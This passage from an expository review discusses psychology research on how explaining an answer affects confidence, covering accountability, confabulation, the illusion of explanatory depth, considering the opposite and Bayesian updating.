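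The mouse explanation becomes more probable because it accounts for more of the evidence. A hungry housemate would explain the missing cheese just as well, but not the hole. Suppose there would almost certainly be a hole if a mouse had come in, but only a one-in-ten chance of one if the housemate had eaten the cheese. Finding the hole then multiplies the odds of a mouse over the housemate by about ten.

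A simpler explanation can also be more likely, but that depends on how common each cause is. Suppose a patient has a rash and a fever, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two unrelated diseases that cause one each. If each of the three diseases affects one person in 20, only one person in 400 has both of the unrelated diseases, so the single disease is 20 times as likely. But if the single disease affects only one person in 1,000, the pair is two and a half times as likely, even though the single disease is still the simpler explanation.

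Schoenherr and Thomson (2021), in *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations*, cite research in which people judged simpler explanations to be more probable even when a more complex one was more likely to be right. In their own experiments, people judged whether short arguments about natural phenomena were logically valid and rated their confidence. Some arguments used mechanical terms, such as "force" and "cause", and others used terms such as "wants" and "believes". After the researchers adjusted for people's performance, overconfidence was greater for invalid arguments in mechanical terms and for valid arguments about wants and beliefs. The first result fits Trout's worry, since people seem to have trusted scientific-sounding arguments more than the logic deserved. The second is harder to explain that way.

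So the features that make explanations satisfying carry some information, but people respond to them even when they carry none. Trout is right about the risk of stopping too early but, on this evidence, too pessimistic about the value of the feeling.

### When one's considerations agree

In 2012 Asher Koriat, who led the Oregon experiments on reasons, proposed a more precise account of what confidence reflects. In his self-consistency model, a person choosing between two answers draws a few considerations from memory, such as facts, associations and hunches, each of which favours one answer. The person picks the answer that more of them favour, and is more confident the more the considerations agree. Confidence therefore reflects how likely the person would be to give the same answer again, which people tend to treat as a sign that the answer is right.

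Most people wrongly think New York is farther north than Rome, perhaps because they think of New York's cold winters. Suppose that 70% of the considerations people might think of favour New York, and that each person draws seven at random and chooses the city that most of them favour. About 87% of people will choose New York, and on average 74% of their considerations will agree with their answer. For those who choose Rome, the average will be only 61%. If confidence rises with this share, the people who wrongly choose New York will be surer than those who correctly choose Rome.

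Koriat found that people are surer of answers that most others also give, whether or not those answers are correct. When the majority is right, as it usually is, confidence is a useful sign of accuracy. On questions like the one about Rome, higher confidence goes with wrong answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about misleading clues, but they based confidence on the track record of a single clue, whereas the self-consistency model bases it on the agreement among several considerations.

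Under this model, explaining should change confidence only if it changes the mix of considerations. Writing down a reason one had already thought of adds nothing to that mix, which fits the Oregon finding that giving supporting reasons left confidence roughly unchanged. A person asked to explain a Medway win, however, collects several considerations that all favour Medway, and so becomes more confident in that outcome.

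The Oregon data also pose a problem for the model. If confidence reflects how far considerations agree, strong objections to an answer should have lowered confidence in that answer, but they made almost no difference. Perhaps the volunteers wrote down objections that had played no part in their choice. If so, the model could still be right, but it would be harder to test by asking people for their reasons, because the reasons they list would be a poor record of the ones they used.

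### Explanations that go badly

Biased search and reliance on the feeling of ease both predict that a person who easily finds good reasons for an answer should become more confident in it. Their predictions differ when explaining goes badly. Someone who is 60% confident that the Sabines lived in India might try to explain why and find no reasons. In support theory, the attempt has added no support for India, so confidence should stay at 60%. If people treat the difficulty as evidence, confidence should fall below 60%.

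The difference is a little less clear, because a person who searches for reasons and finds none might reasonably take that lack as evidence, however easy or hard the search felt. Only experiments like the one with the music, which change how people interpret the feeling without changing the task, can separate the effect of the feeling from the effect of the missing reasons.

Some results fit the prediction. People became less confident in their estimates of an insect's poison when they had to explain them to a stranger, though the drop could have other causes. In Markman and Hirt's study, football fans who were asked to explain a rival's win gave only weak explanations. Notre Dame fans who explained a Miami win then rated Notre Dame's chances about half a point higher than fans who explained nothing, and Miami fans who explained a Notre Dame win shifted about as far in Miami's favour. Both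 groups largely failed to explain the outcome they were given and moved away from it, but the shifts were too small to be statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

The geology tests suggest otherwise. Some students must have found their answers hard to explain, yet average confidence did not fall. Good explanations might have raised confidence as much as bad ones lowered it. But students can probably explain their right answers more easily than their wrong ones, so in that case confidence ratings should have distinguished right from wrong answers better among students who explained than among those who didn't. They did not, though the students who didn't explain may have silently noticed the same difficulty.

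The clearest drops in confidence occur when people try to explain a device and then judge how well they understand it. But a person who cannot explain an answer may still be right to be confident in it.

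## Commitment to a choice and the wish to defend it

Biased search and a feeling of ease could raise the confidence of someone who doesn't care what the answer is. But a person who has told a friend that the Sabines lived in India has also taken a position, and may then look for reasons to defend it instead of checking whether it is right, especially if the friend is likely to argue.

### Talking a decision over

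Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, ran three studies in which people discussed a decision with others and then made it alone. When people predicted sports results, discussion raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy, calibration or resolution. Confidence also rose when people discussed dilemmas about risk, which typically ask questions such as whether someone should leave a secure job for a better-paid but uncertain one.

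Heath and Gonzalez found little sign that people changed their choice, or became less sure of it, after hearing arguments against it. Even people whose partners all disagreed with them often did neither. If discussion raised confidence because people learned something from it, opposing arguments should have had one of these effects.

Instead, they suggest that discussion forces people to explain their choices, and that building this rationale makes them surer. In the third study, people working alone built a case for their position and again became more confident.

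In experiments on people's own answers, confidence mostly stayed level or fell, and Heath and Gonzalez's study is the clearest exception. It conflicts with Koriat and colleagues' second Oregon experiment, in which writing a supporting reason left confidence unchanged. Building a case may raise confidence more than writing down one reason does. People may also defend a decision or a prediction more readily than a quiz answer they half guessed. Heath and Gonzalez call their test preliminary, and it can't show which of these differences matters.

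Discussion can also make people more accurate. Minson et al. (2011) asked pairs of people to estimate quantities, and found that accuracy improved more when pairs discussed and agreed on a joint estimate than when they only exchanged numbers. In another comparison, some people asked about the basis of their partner's estimates and others explained their own. Those who asked questions moved further toward their partner's estimates and improved more in accuracy. Explaining a view may make it harder to give up, but people who ask questions also learn more about their partner's reasons, which could account for the difference.

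Agreeing with a partner may also make people less open to outside advice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, pairs in another study were more confident than individuals and gave less weight to outside estimates. Their own estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to the outside ones.

### Expecting to justify a judgement

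Psychologists call the expectation that one may have to justify one's views to others "accountability". It can make confidence more realistic, depending on when the expectation arises.

In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987), participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and predicted their answers to 16 others. Some participants knew that their predictions would be anonymous. Others learned, either before or after seeing the first 16 answers, that they would have to justify their predictions. Those who knew beforehand formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted their answers more accurately and had more realistic confidence than the other two groups. Being told afterwards made no detectable difference, perhaps because participants had already made up their minds about the test-takers.

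*The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (Ruscio, 2000) repeated only the condition that had worked, in which people know from the start that they will have to justify their method. Undergraduates used personality test scores to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was. For each man, they also gave a range that they were 75% sure contained the true score. Half expected to justify their method to other participants in a recorded discussion.

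The ranges should have contained the true score three times in four. For the typical participant they did so 38% of the time, and nobody managed more than 62%. The students who expected to justify themselves did better, by about 0.6 standard deviations judging by the published test statistic. This benefit appeared when all the test scores they had to work with were good predictors, but not when Ruscio added scores that he had told them were poor predictors.

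Accountability did not detectably change the accuracy of the predictions, so the accountable students probably just gave wider ranges. Ruscio had thought accuracy might even fall, because Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expect to justify themselves also give weight to irrelevant information.

In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they reached the judgement than in the result.

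Lerner and Tetlock also ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. Someone who expects tough questions might write 70% while still feeling 90% sure. In the personality study, accountable participants also made more accurate predictions, which caution in reporting confidence can't explain by itself. Such caution could fully explain Ruscio's results.

Accountability for results may work differently over longer periods. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. The accountable forecasters outperformed the others, and those accountable for their results were more accurate than those accountable for their reasoning. Forecasters in a tournament find out whether they were right, but most people in accountability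 experiments never do.

### Justifying a position already taken

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested whether taking a position changes the reasons people give. The 325 participants rated four controversial policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons, and had five minutes to write down their thoughts on all four. Some wrote before rating the policies and some afterwards. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, and the rest expected to justify them to another participant. The researchers described this other participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description.

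Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric got a 1, and someone who weighed disgust at the worst crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3. The table gives the average scores.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before rating the policies | Thoughts written after rating the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
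| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected an audience but did not know its views, and who had not yet taken a position, wrote the most complex thoughts. Tetlock and colleagues think they were anticipating objections. People who had already committed themselves and expected an audience wrote simpler thoughts than people who expected no audience. The researchers call this "defensive bolstering", or thinking of reasons why one is right and potential critics are wrong.

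Accountability can also make people less independent. When people wrote their thoughts first and knew the audience's views, they tended to move towards those views. On a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal), their attitudes averaged 5.48 when they expected a liberal audience, 4.36 when they expected a conservative one and 4.80 when they expected none.

Among people who expected no audience, committing to a position did not make their thoughts simpler. This suggests that a private choice is not enough to make people defensive. But the choice may have affected which reasons they wrote down. Most participants leaned liberal, and those who expected no audience listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they rated the policies first, compared with 1.75 if they wrote first.

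Tetlock and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the experiment shows that people's reasons became more one-sided but does not show that they became surer of their positions. Written thoughts are also an incomplete record of thinking. Someone who rated the policies first may have considered the objections, settled on a view, and then written down only the reasons for it.

### Reasons made up afterwards

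People can also give reasons that played no part in their choice. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked why, shoppers mentioned qualities of the stockings, but not their position.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have no access to the mental processes behind such choices and instead offer a reason that seems plausible. Philosophers and psychologists call this confabulation. Unlike a liar, a person who confabulates believes the explanation.

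Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes two other possible interpretations of the shoppers' answers. Suppose a shopper says the chosen pair was the brightest. The pair's position might have made it look brightest, in which case the shopper has explained the choice correctly but is wrong about the stockings. Or the shopper might have taken "why?" as a request for a good reason to choose that pair, not for the cause of the choice. Bortolotti favours Nisbett and Wilson's interpretation, but under all three the shopper ends up with a false belief that one pair is brighter than the others.

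The shopper now has a new reason to think the choice was a good one, so their confidence in it might rest partly on a brightness that doesn't exist. Bortolotti also suggests that people give a reason, even a bad one, instead of saying they don't know because it helps them see themselves as competent and coherent, which may in turn help them pursue their goals.

Experiments on "choice blindness" make it easier to tell that a reason is invented. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings,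 that only the rejected face had.

These participants mistook an answer the experimenter had given them for their own, so the method combines the two kinds of explaining that most other studies keep apart. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues used it to test whether explaining such an answer strengthens it. They asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. Some participants only had to confirm the changed answers, and others also had to argue for them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they rated the issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers, considerably more so among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

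The participants rated their opinions, which have no right answer, so this isn't quite a rise in confidence. Still, it shows that arguing for a position can strengthen it when people wrongly believe they already held it. Their arguments were probably new to them, unlike many of the reasons people give for answers they really chose.

### New evidence after a choice

Evidence that arrives after a choice can correct people's confidence in it, at least in judgements about what they see, which suggests that people do not only defend their choices. Moran, Teodorescu and Usher (2015) reported this in *Post choice information integration as a causal determinant of confidence*. In a typical visual judgement task, a person decides whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right and then rates their confidence. In three experiments, the researchers varied how much visual information was available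 after the choice, and found that this affected how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People go on taking in information after they choose, and if they chose wrongly, this information tends to contradict the choice and lower their confidence.

This is a problem for theories in which confidence depends only on the evidence that led to the choice. Moran and colleagues compare Koriat's self-consistency model to such theories.

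People may still weigh the later evidence unfairly. In 2018 Bharath Talluri and colleagues had people watch two clouds of moving dots, one after the other. Participants made a choice about the direction of the first cloud, then saw the second and estimated the average direction of both. They were more sensitive to the second cloud when it agreed with their choice than when it contradicted it. The researchers found a similar bias when people averaged numbers. So people seem to use evidence against a choice, but give it less weight than evidence in its favour. It is uncertain how far this applies to verbal reasons, since watching dots for a second or two is very different from thinking about a question such as whether the Sabines lived in India.

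In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw found that business students put more money into a failing part of a company if they had chosen to fund it themselves than if somebody else had. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and one explanation is that people want to show that their original choice was right. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports only partial support for Staw's result.

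It is also uncertain why people escalate their commitment to a bad choice. A 1987 study had suggested that people look for information in a biased way after a choice has gone badly, but Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no such bias in three experiments, one of which repeated the original with a much larger sample. In another influential study, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people escalate less if they have to answer for how they decide, and more if they have to answer for the outcome. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the one recorded attempt to repeat that result as a failure. It is plausible that people stick to bad choices in order to justify them, but these experiments support the idea less well than textbooks might suggest.

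### Telling defence from biased search

Both biased search and the wish to defend a choice lead people to think of reasons on one side, so researchers can't tell from the reasons which is at work. They can better distinguish the two by varying who chose the answer and whether anyone will hear the explanation. The predictions below assume that people who choose their own answer search for reasons before choosing, and that people are defensive mainly in front of an audience.

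| Situation | Biased search predicts | Defending a choice predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining an assigned possibility in writing | Rise | No change | Rise |
| Explaining one's own answer in writing | Little change | Little change | Usually little change, but a rise in Heath and Gonzalez's third study |
| Explaining one's own answer to other people | Little change | Rise | A rise after discussing decisions, and a fall after explaining estimates of an insect's poison |

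People became more confident in possibilities they had been assigned to explain. This is strong evidence that defending a choice can't be the whole explanation, because they had no choice to defend. When people explained two different outcomes in turn, explaining the second removed the effect of explaining the first. This counts against the idea that writing an argument for something commits people to it a little, since they should then have felt committed to both outcomes.

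The results for people's own answers do less to distinguish the two accounts. Both can explain why writing down a reason in private changes little. Neither easily explains why building a case alone raised confidence in the third study, unless the case included reasons people had not thought of before. The discussion results seem to favour the defence account, but people in a discussion also hear each other's reasons, and they may become surer simply because somebody agrees with them.

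Explaining an estimate of an insect's poison is a purer test of the wish to defend an answer, since participants explained their estimate to someone who could not reply. Their confidence fell, whereas a wish to defend the estimate would be expected to raise it. However, the other person needed to reproduce the estimate, not criticise it, so participants may have had little reason to be defensive.

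A better test would add a critic to the card trick from the choice blindness studies. Some people would explain the answer they had really chosen, and others would explain a swapped answer that they believed they had chosen. Half of each group would expect the critic to question them, and everyone would then state the probability that the answer was right. If confidence rose only among people who expected the critic, that would point to a wish to defend the choice. If it rose mainly for swapped answers, with or without the critic, that would point to new reasons found in a one-sided search.

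## When explaining lowers confidence

Explaining can also make people less sure. After trying to explain how a zipper or a tax policy works, people usually rate their understanding of it lower than before. People who became more confident in an outcome by explaining it often lose that extra confidence after explaining why a rival outcome might happen. These results contradict the explanation effect less than they seem to, because many of these people were explaining and rating different things than the students who explained a football win.

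### How a zipper works

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to explain how things work, and showed that people tend to overestimate their understanding of such things. This tendency is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

In *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to lead to the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

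Someone explaining how a zipper works might write that the slider pushes the two rows of teeth together. It is harder to explain why the teeth stay together when you pull the two sides apart, and why the same slider opens them again. Many people have never asked themselves these questions, and they rated their understanding lower after writing the explanation than before.

The drop in confidence was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Most people can tell in advance whether they know the capital of Peru, but they are worse at telling whether they could explain how a speedometer works. Later researchers found this overconfidence in children, and in experts as well as novices. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) argues that lay people's explanations are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent,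 and that scientists' explanations may not be so different.

Part of the drop may come from people reading the question differently the second time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous in English. Someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker probably wants to know how to connect a phone, not how the speaker uses radio waves. A participant could reasonably rate their understanding of a can opener 6 out of 7 because they know how to use one, then lower the rating to 3 after finding out that the researcher meant the mechanism. This participant has learned what the question meant, but not necessarily anything about the limits of their knowledge.

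A rating of how well someone understands a mechanism is different from their confidence that an answer is correct. Someone can rate their understanding of helicopters at 2 out of 7 and still be justifiably 99% sure that helicopters fly. A drop in rated understanding therefore doesn't show that confidence in any particular claim has dropped.

### How a tax policy works

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people also overrate their understanding of political policies, and whether finding this out makes their views more moderate. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a national flat tax and merit-based pay for teachers. After they explained how two of the policies would work, their average rating for those two fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

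The researchers also measured how extreme people's positions were, from 0 for neutral to 3 for the strongest support or opposition. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to look more moderate after writing a poor explanation, so the other 111 gave their position only after explaining. Their average was 1.19, also lower than the first group's average before explaining.

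In this experiment, people reported how certain they were of their position, which is close to confidence. Those whose rated understanding fell more tended to be less certain (a correlation of .31). But they reported their certainty only after explaining, so the experiment can't show that explaining lowered it.

The analysis of the second experiment included 47 people who explained how policies would work and 65 who listed reasons for their own position. Explaining how the policies would work lowered both people's ratings of their own understanding and the extremity of their positions, as before. Listing reasons did not change extremity, and it lowered ratings of understanding only slightly, mostly among people who couldn't think of any reason.

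Fernbach and colleagues use the difference between giving reasons and explaining a mechanism to reconcile their results with the explanation effect. A person can oppose a flat tax because it seems unfair, or because a friend said it had failed elsewhere, without knowing how one would work. Reasons like these are easy to find and may strengthen the person's opposition. Explaining the mechanism means working out what people would pay, how they would respond and what would happen to government revenue, which makes gaps in the person's understanding hard to miss.

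In the third experiment, people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on one of the policies. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had explained how the policy would work were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

The evidence that explaining made people more moderate was weak from the start. The shift in the first experiment was about an eighth of a point on a scale from 0 to 3, and the difference in moderation between the two ways of explaining was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

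### Replications of the policy experiments

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no more moderate.

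*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) found the opposite of the original result in a sample of 5,139 people in Hong Kong. Participants took more extreme positions when they had explained their understanding of a policy. The study followed a period of political conflict and covered more controversial policies than the original study. Participants may have treated a request to explain a policy as a chance to argue for or against it, though this is only a guess.

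Making people aware of their ignorance may not improve their attitudes towards opponents either. In a preregistered experiment with 296 people, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (*I Know That I Know Nothing*) found no evidence that this weakened the link between disagreeing with a group and being prejudiced against it.

Trying to explain a policy seems to lower people's ratings of how well they understand it, but there is little reason to think it moderates their views. The evidence on giving *reasons* for a political view is also mixed. Crawford and Ruscio found that people who justified their beliefs came to hold them more strongly, as older studies had reported. But Fernbach and colleagues had found no overall change, and PoliSciData's *Why Asking Voters to Explain Their Views Doesn't Change Much* summarises an experiment by Jack Blumenau in which giving reasons made little difference.

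### Explaining one thing and doubting another

If people lower their ratings because they notice gaps in what they know about zippers, explaining a zipper should not affect how well they think they understand snow. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. Participants rated how well they understood six things, tried to explain one of them, and then rated all six again. In the first two experiments, all six were mechanical devices. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions, such as how trade with China affects Americans.

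In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table gives the average drop in rated understanding on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | The thing people explained | The five things they did not explain | All six things, for people who copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | No such group |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
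| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who explained one thing lowered their ratings of the others at least as much as their rating of the one they had explained. The control group's ratings also fell, by almost half as much as the explainers' in the second experiment, so some of the drop comes from rating the same things twice. Without a control group, researchers will overestimate the effect of explaining.

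The evidence that explaining something lowers people's ratings of it is weaker than one would expect for such a well-known effect. In the second experiment, the drop was significantly larger than the control group's only on a one-sided test (p = .046), which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The difference would not have been significant on an ordinary two-sided test. In the third experiment, the two groups' drops were nearly the same, at 0.21 and 0.15. Ratings of things people had not explained differed more clearly from the control group's.

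Meyers and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who fail to explain a zipper may feel ignorant in general and start to doubt what they know about snow as well. Or the illusion may be part of a general overconfidence, not specific to mechanisms, that a single failure reduces. The team had found a similar effect in 2020. People who had tried and failed to explain an economic issue revised their opinions more towards economists' views than towards those of the general public. So did people who had instead tried to explain how a helicopter takes off.

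Meyers and colleagues argue against the idea that people lower all their ratings because they think the researcher expects them to. In the third experiment, people who explained how snow forms or how a speedometer works then rated their understanding of that topic slightly higher and their understanding of everything else lower. People trying to please the researcher should have lowered both. But only about 20 people explained each topic, so this pattern could be chance.

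Uneven dropout may also have affected the comparison. In the third experiment, 119 people finished in the explaining group and 145 in the control group. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance suggests more people gave up when they had to explain something. If those who stayed were more willing to question themselves, their ratings might have fallen more for that reason. Against this, the researchers point out that the effects were smaller in the third experiment than in the second, although the imbalance was larger.

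Even if a feeling of ignorance spreads in this way, it may not lower confidence in answers. Explaining an estimate of an insect's poison lowered people's confidence in that estimate compared with their estimates just before and after it. A general loss of confidence would not explain this difference.

### Considering the opposite

Confidence can also fall because people think of arguments for the other side. This differs from the illusion of explanatory depth, because people can explain the other side well and still become less sure of their own view.

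Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, suggested that several biases all arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this with 150 people in two experiments. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. People usually find the research on their own side more convincing and come away with a stronger view. Some participants were told to ask themselves, as they read, whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced the bias, but telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not. Considering the opposite also reduced bias in the second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality.

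Asking people to be fair didn't help, even though it was the more obvious hint about how the researchers wanted them to behave. This makes it less likely that considering the opposite worked only because people were following a hint. People probably already thought they were being fair. Telling them to consider the opposite gave them something specific to do. But Lord and colleagues measured how people judged evidence and tested their impressions, so the experiments don't show whether considering the opposite improves confidence ratings.

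The experiments on explaining a second outcome come closer to measuring confidence, because people in them judged how likely something was. Hirt and Markman list several in which explaining the opposite outcome reduced the explanation bias. In one, from 1982, Craig Anderson found that explaining both possible outcomes also reduced the bias if people did it before they saw any evidence, while they still had no theory to defend.

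Explaining any plausible alternative, not just the opposite, also worked in Hirt and Markman's experiments. They considered three possible reasons for this, which predict different ratings. Suppose some students explain why taking risks might make firefighters successful, while others explain why it might lead to failure. Both groups then explain why risk-taking and success might be unrelated.

If students averaged the ratings that each explanation produced on its own, the first group would come out at about 9.1 on the 13-point scale and the second at about 7.0. If they were confused and chose the middle of the scale, both groups would be at 7. If explaining a second outcome made them consider all the possibilities afresh, both groups should end up wherever they found the relationship easiest to imagine, perhaps near the 8.24 of students who had explained nothing. Hirt and Markman concluded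 that the last account was right. Confusion should also have made students less confident in their final ratings, but the researchers detected no such difference.

This suggests that explaining an alternative mainly removes confidence that the first explanation had added. Results are mixed on whether it makes people less sure of an answer they chose themselves. In Oregon, writing a contradicting reason hardly lowered confidence, but Wright and Wolff's prompts did lower it, and in Ohio, explaining each option in turn reduced overconfidence.

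### Too many alternatives

Asking people for many alternative explanations can increase bias, even if asking for one reduces it. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Participants listed either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who listed ten found the task difficult and showed more.

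The researchers think people took the difficulty of thinking of alternatives as a sign that there were few other ways the event could have gone. The experiments in which women recalled six or twelve examples of their own assertiveness rest on the same idea. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz tested it by changing how people interpreted the difficulty. Participants listed four or twelve ways in which a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, unless people put the difficulty down to their own lack of knowledge, in which case there was a trend in the opposite direction.

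Explaining something that did happen can also make it seem less likely. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), this happened to people who listed many thoughts about a known outcome. Contracting the brow muscles, which people normally do when concentrating, had the same effect.

Under support theory, listing ten alternatives should lower confidence at least as much as listing two, unless people also treat the difficulty of finding them as evidence. If the results are right, this is a real limit on considering the opposite. But the same small group of researchers ran all of these experiments, and large replications of the assertiveness experiment, which relies on the same mechanism, found no significant effect. In most of the original experiments, participants also already knew the outcome. Someone wondering whether the Sabines lived in India doesn't know the answer,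 and may react differently when alternatives are hard to find.

There is less doubt that an alternative must seem plausible to help much, as Hirt and Markman found. When asking people to consider the other side, it is therefore sensible to ask for one or two alternatives that could really be true.

### When to expect a rise, a fall or no change

Explaining why Medway might win takes only one believable story, so people have no reason to notice what they left out, whereas explaining how a speedometer works takes every step, so a missing one is easy to notice. This difference may be enough to explain why the first task tends to raise ratings and the second tends to lower them. But the ratings also measure different things, because people rate how likely an outcome is in the first task and how well they understand something in the second. In principle, someone who explains how a flat tax would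 raise revenue could become more confident that it would, while also feeling that they understand the process less well.

An experiment could test this by asking some people why a claim is true and others how the mechanism behind it works, then asking everyone how likely the claim is to be true. Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment was close to this design, but they had dropped the question about certainty.

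The table combines the type of explanation, the number of sides people explain and whether the attempt succeeds. Researchers have rarely measured success, so in most rows success is inferred from how hard the task was.

| What people explain | Sides | Does the attempt succeed? | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why an assigned possibility might be true | One | Yes | Rise in its judged probability | Strong: firefighter and football experiments |
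| Why an assigned possibility might be true | One | No | No change, or a small shift away from it | Weak: fans explaining a rival's win |
| Why their own answer is right | One | Yes | Little or no change | Fairly good for factual questions; mixed for decisions and political views |
| Why their own answer is right | One | No | Fall | No direct test |
| Why an assigned possibility, and then another, might be true | Several | Yes | The rise from the first explanation disappears | Good: Hirt and Markman and earlier studies |
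| Why their own answer and another might be true | Several | Yes | Fall, or no change | Mixed: Oregon and Ohio experiments |
| Why other outcomes might be true | Several | No | Little correction, or a rise | Some: implausible alternatives, and long lists in studies of hindsight |
| How something works | One | Yes | No fall | Weak: people explaining familiar procedures |
| How something works | One | No | Fall in rated understanding | Good, though some of the fall comes from rating twice |
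| How they reached their own estimate | One | Unclear | Small fall in confidence | Two experiments on insects |
| How several rival mechanisms work | Several | Either | Unknown | None |

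## What confidence is worth after an explanation

The experiments described so far show how explaining an answer changes people's confidence in it, but not whether the change is justified. People may have learned something when they think of a good reason and become surer, or when they look for a reason, find none and become less sure.

### When a rise is justified

Finding an explanation is evidence for an answer only if people are more likely to find one when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how much it should count:

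odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of finding an explanation if the answer is right) / (chance of finding one if it is wrong)

Suppose someone is 60% confident that the Sabines lived in India, which means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose also that they can find an explanation for 90% of the answers they get right and 80% of the answers they get wrong. Finding one for India multiplies the odds by 90/80, to about 1.69, which raises confidence to 63%. Raising it to 75% would require doubling the odds, so they would have to find explanations twice as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

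If someone can explain any answer, right or wrong, being able to explain one does not change the odds that it is right. The students in the first firefighter experiment could explain whichever relationship they were randomly assigned, so being able to explain it was no evidence about firefighters. People who are good at arguing should therefore gain less confidence from explaining an answer than people who often get stuck.

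Failing to explain an answer is also evidence about whether it is right. The person in the example fails to explain 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so a failure should halve the odds that the answer is right and cut confidence from 60% to 43%. Out of 100 answers held at 60%, this person would explain 86 and fail to explain 14, and their average confidence after these adjustments would still be 60%. The average stays the same whatever the two failure rates are. If people are already well calibrated and keep their answers, explaining can justify changes in individual ratings but not in the average. So when explaining raises mean confidence and accuracy stays the same, the rise is unjustified unless people were underconfident beforehand.

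Which explanation a person finds also matters. Almost anyone can think that "Sabines" sounds like the name of an Indian people, but the legend of the Sabine women would rarely come to mind if Rome were the wrong answer. If a memory like that turned up six times as often for right answers as for wrong ones, it should raise someone's confidence in Rome from 60% to 90%. But they should count it only once. Someone who is already at 90% because of the legend should stay there after writing it down as their reason. Counting it again would take them to 98%.

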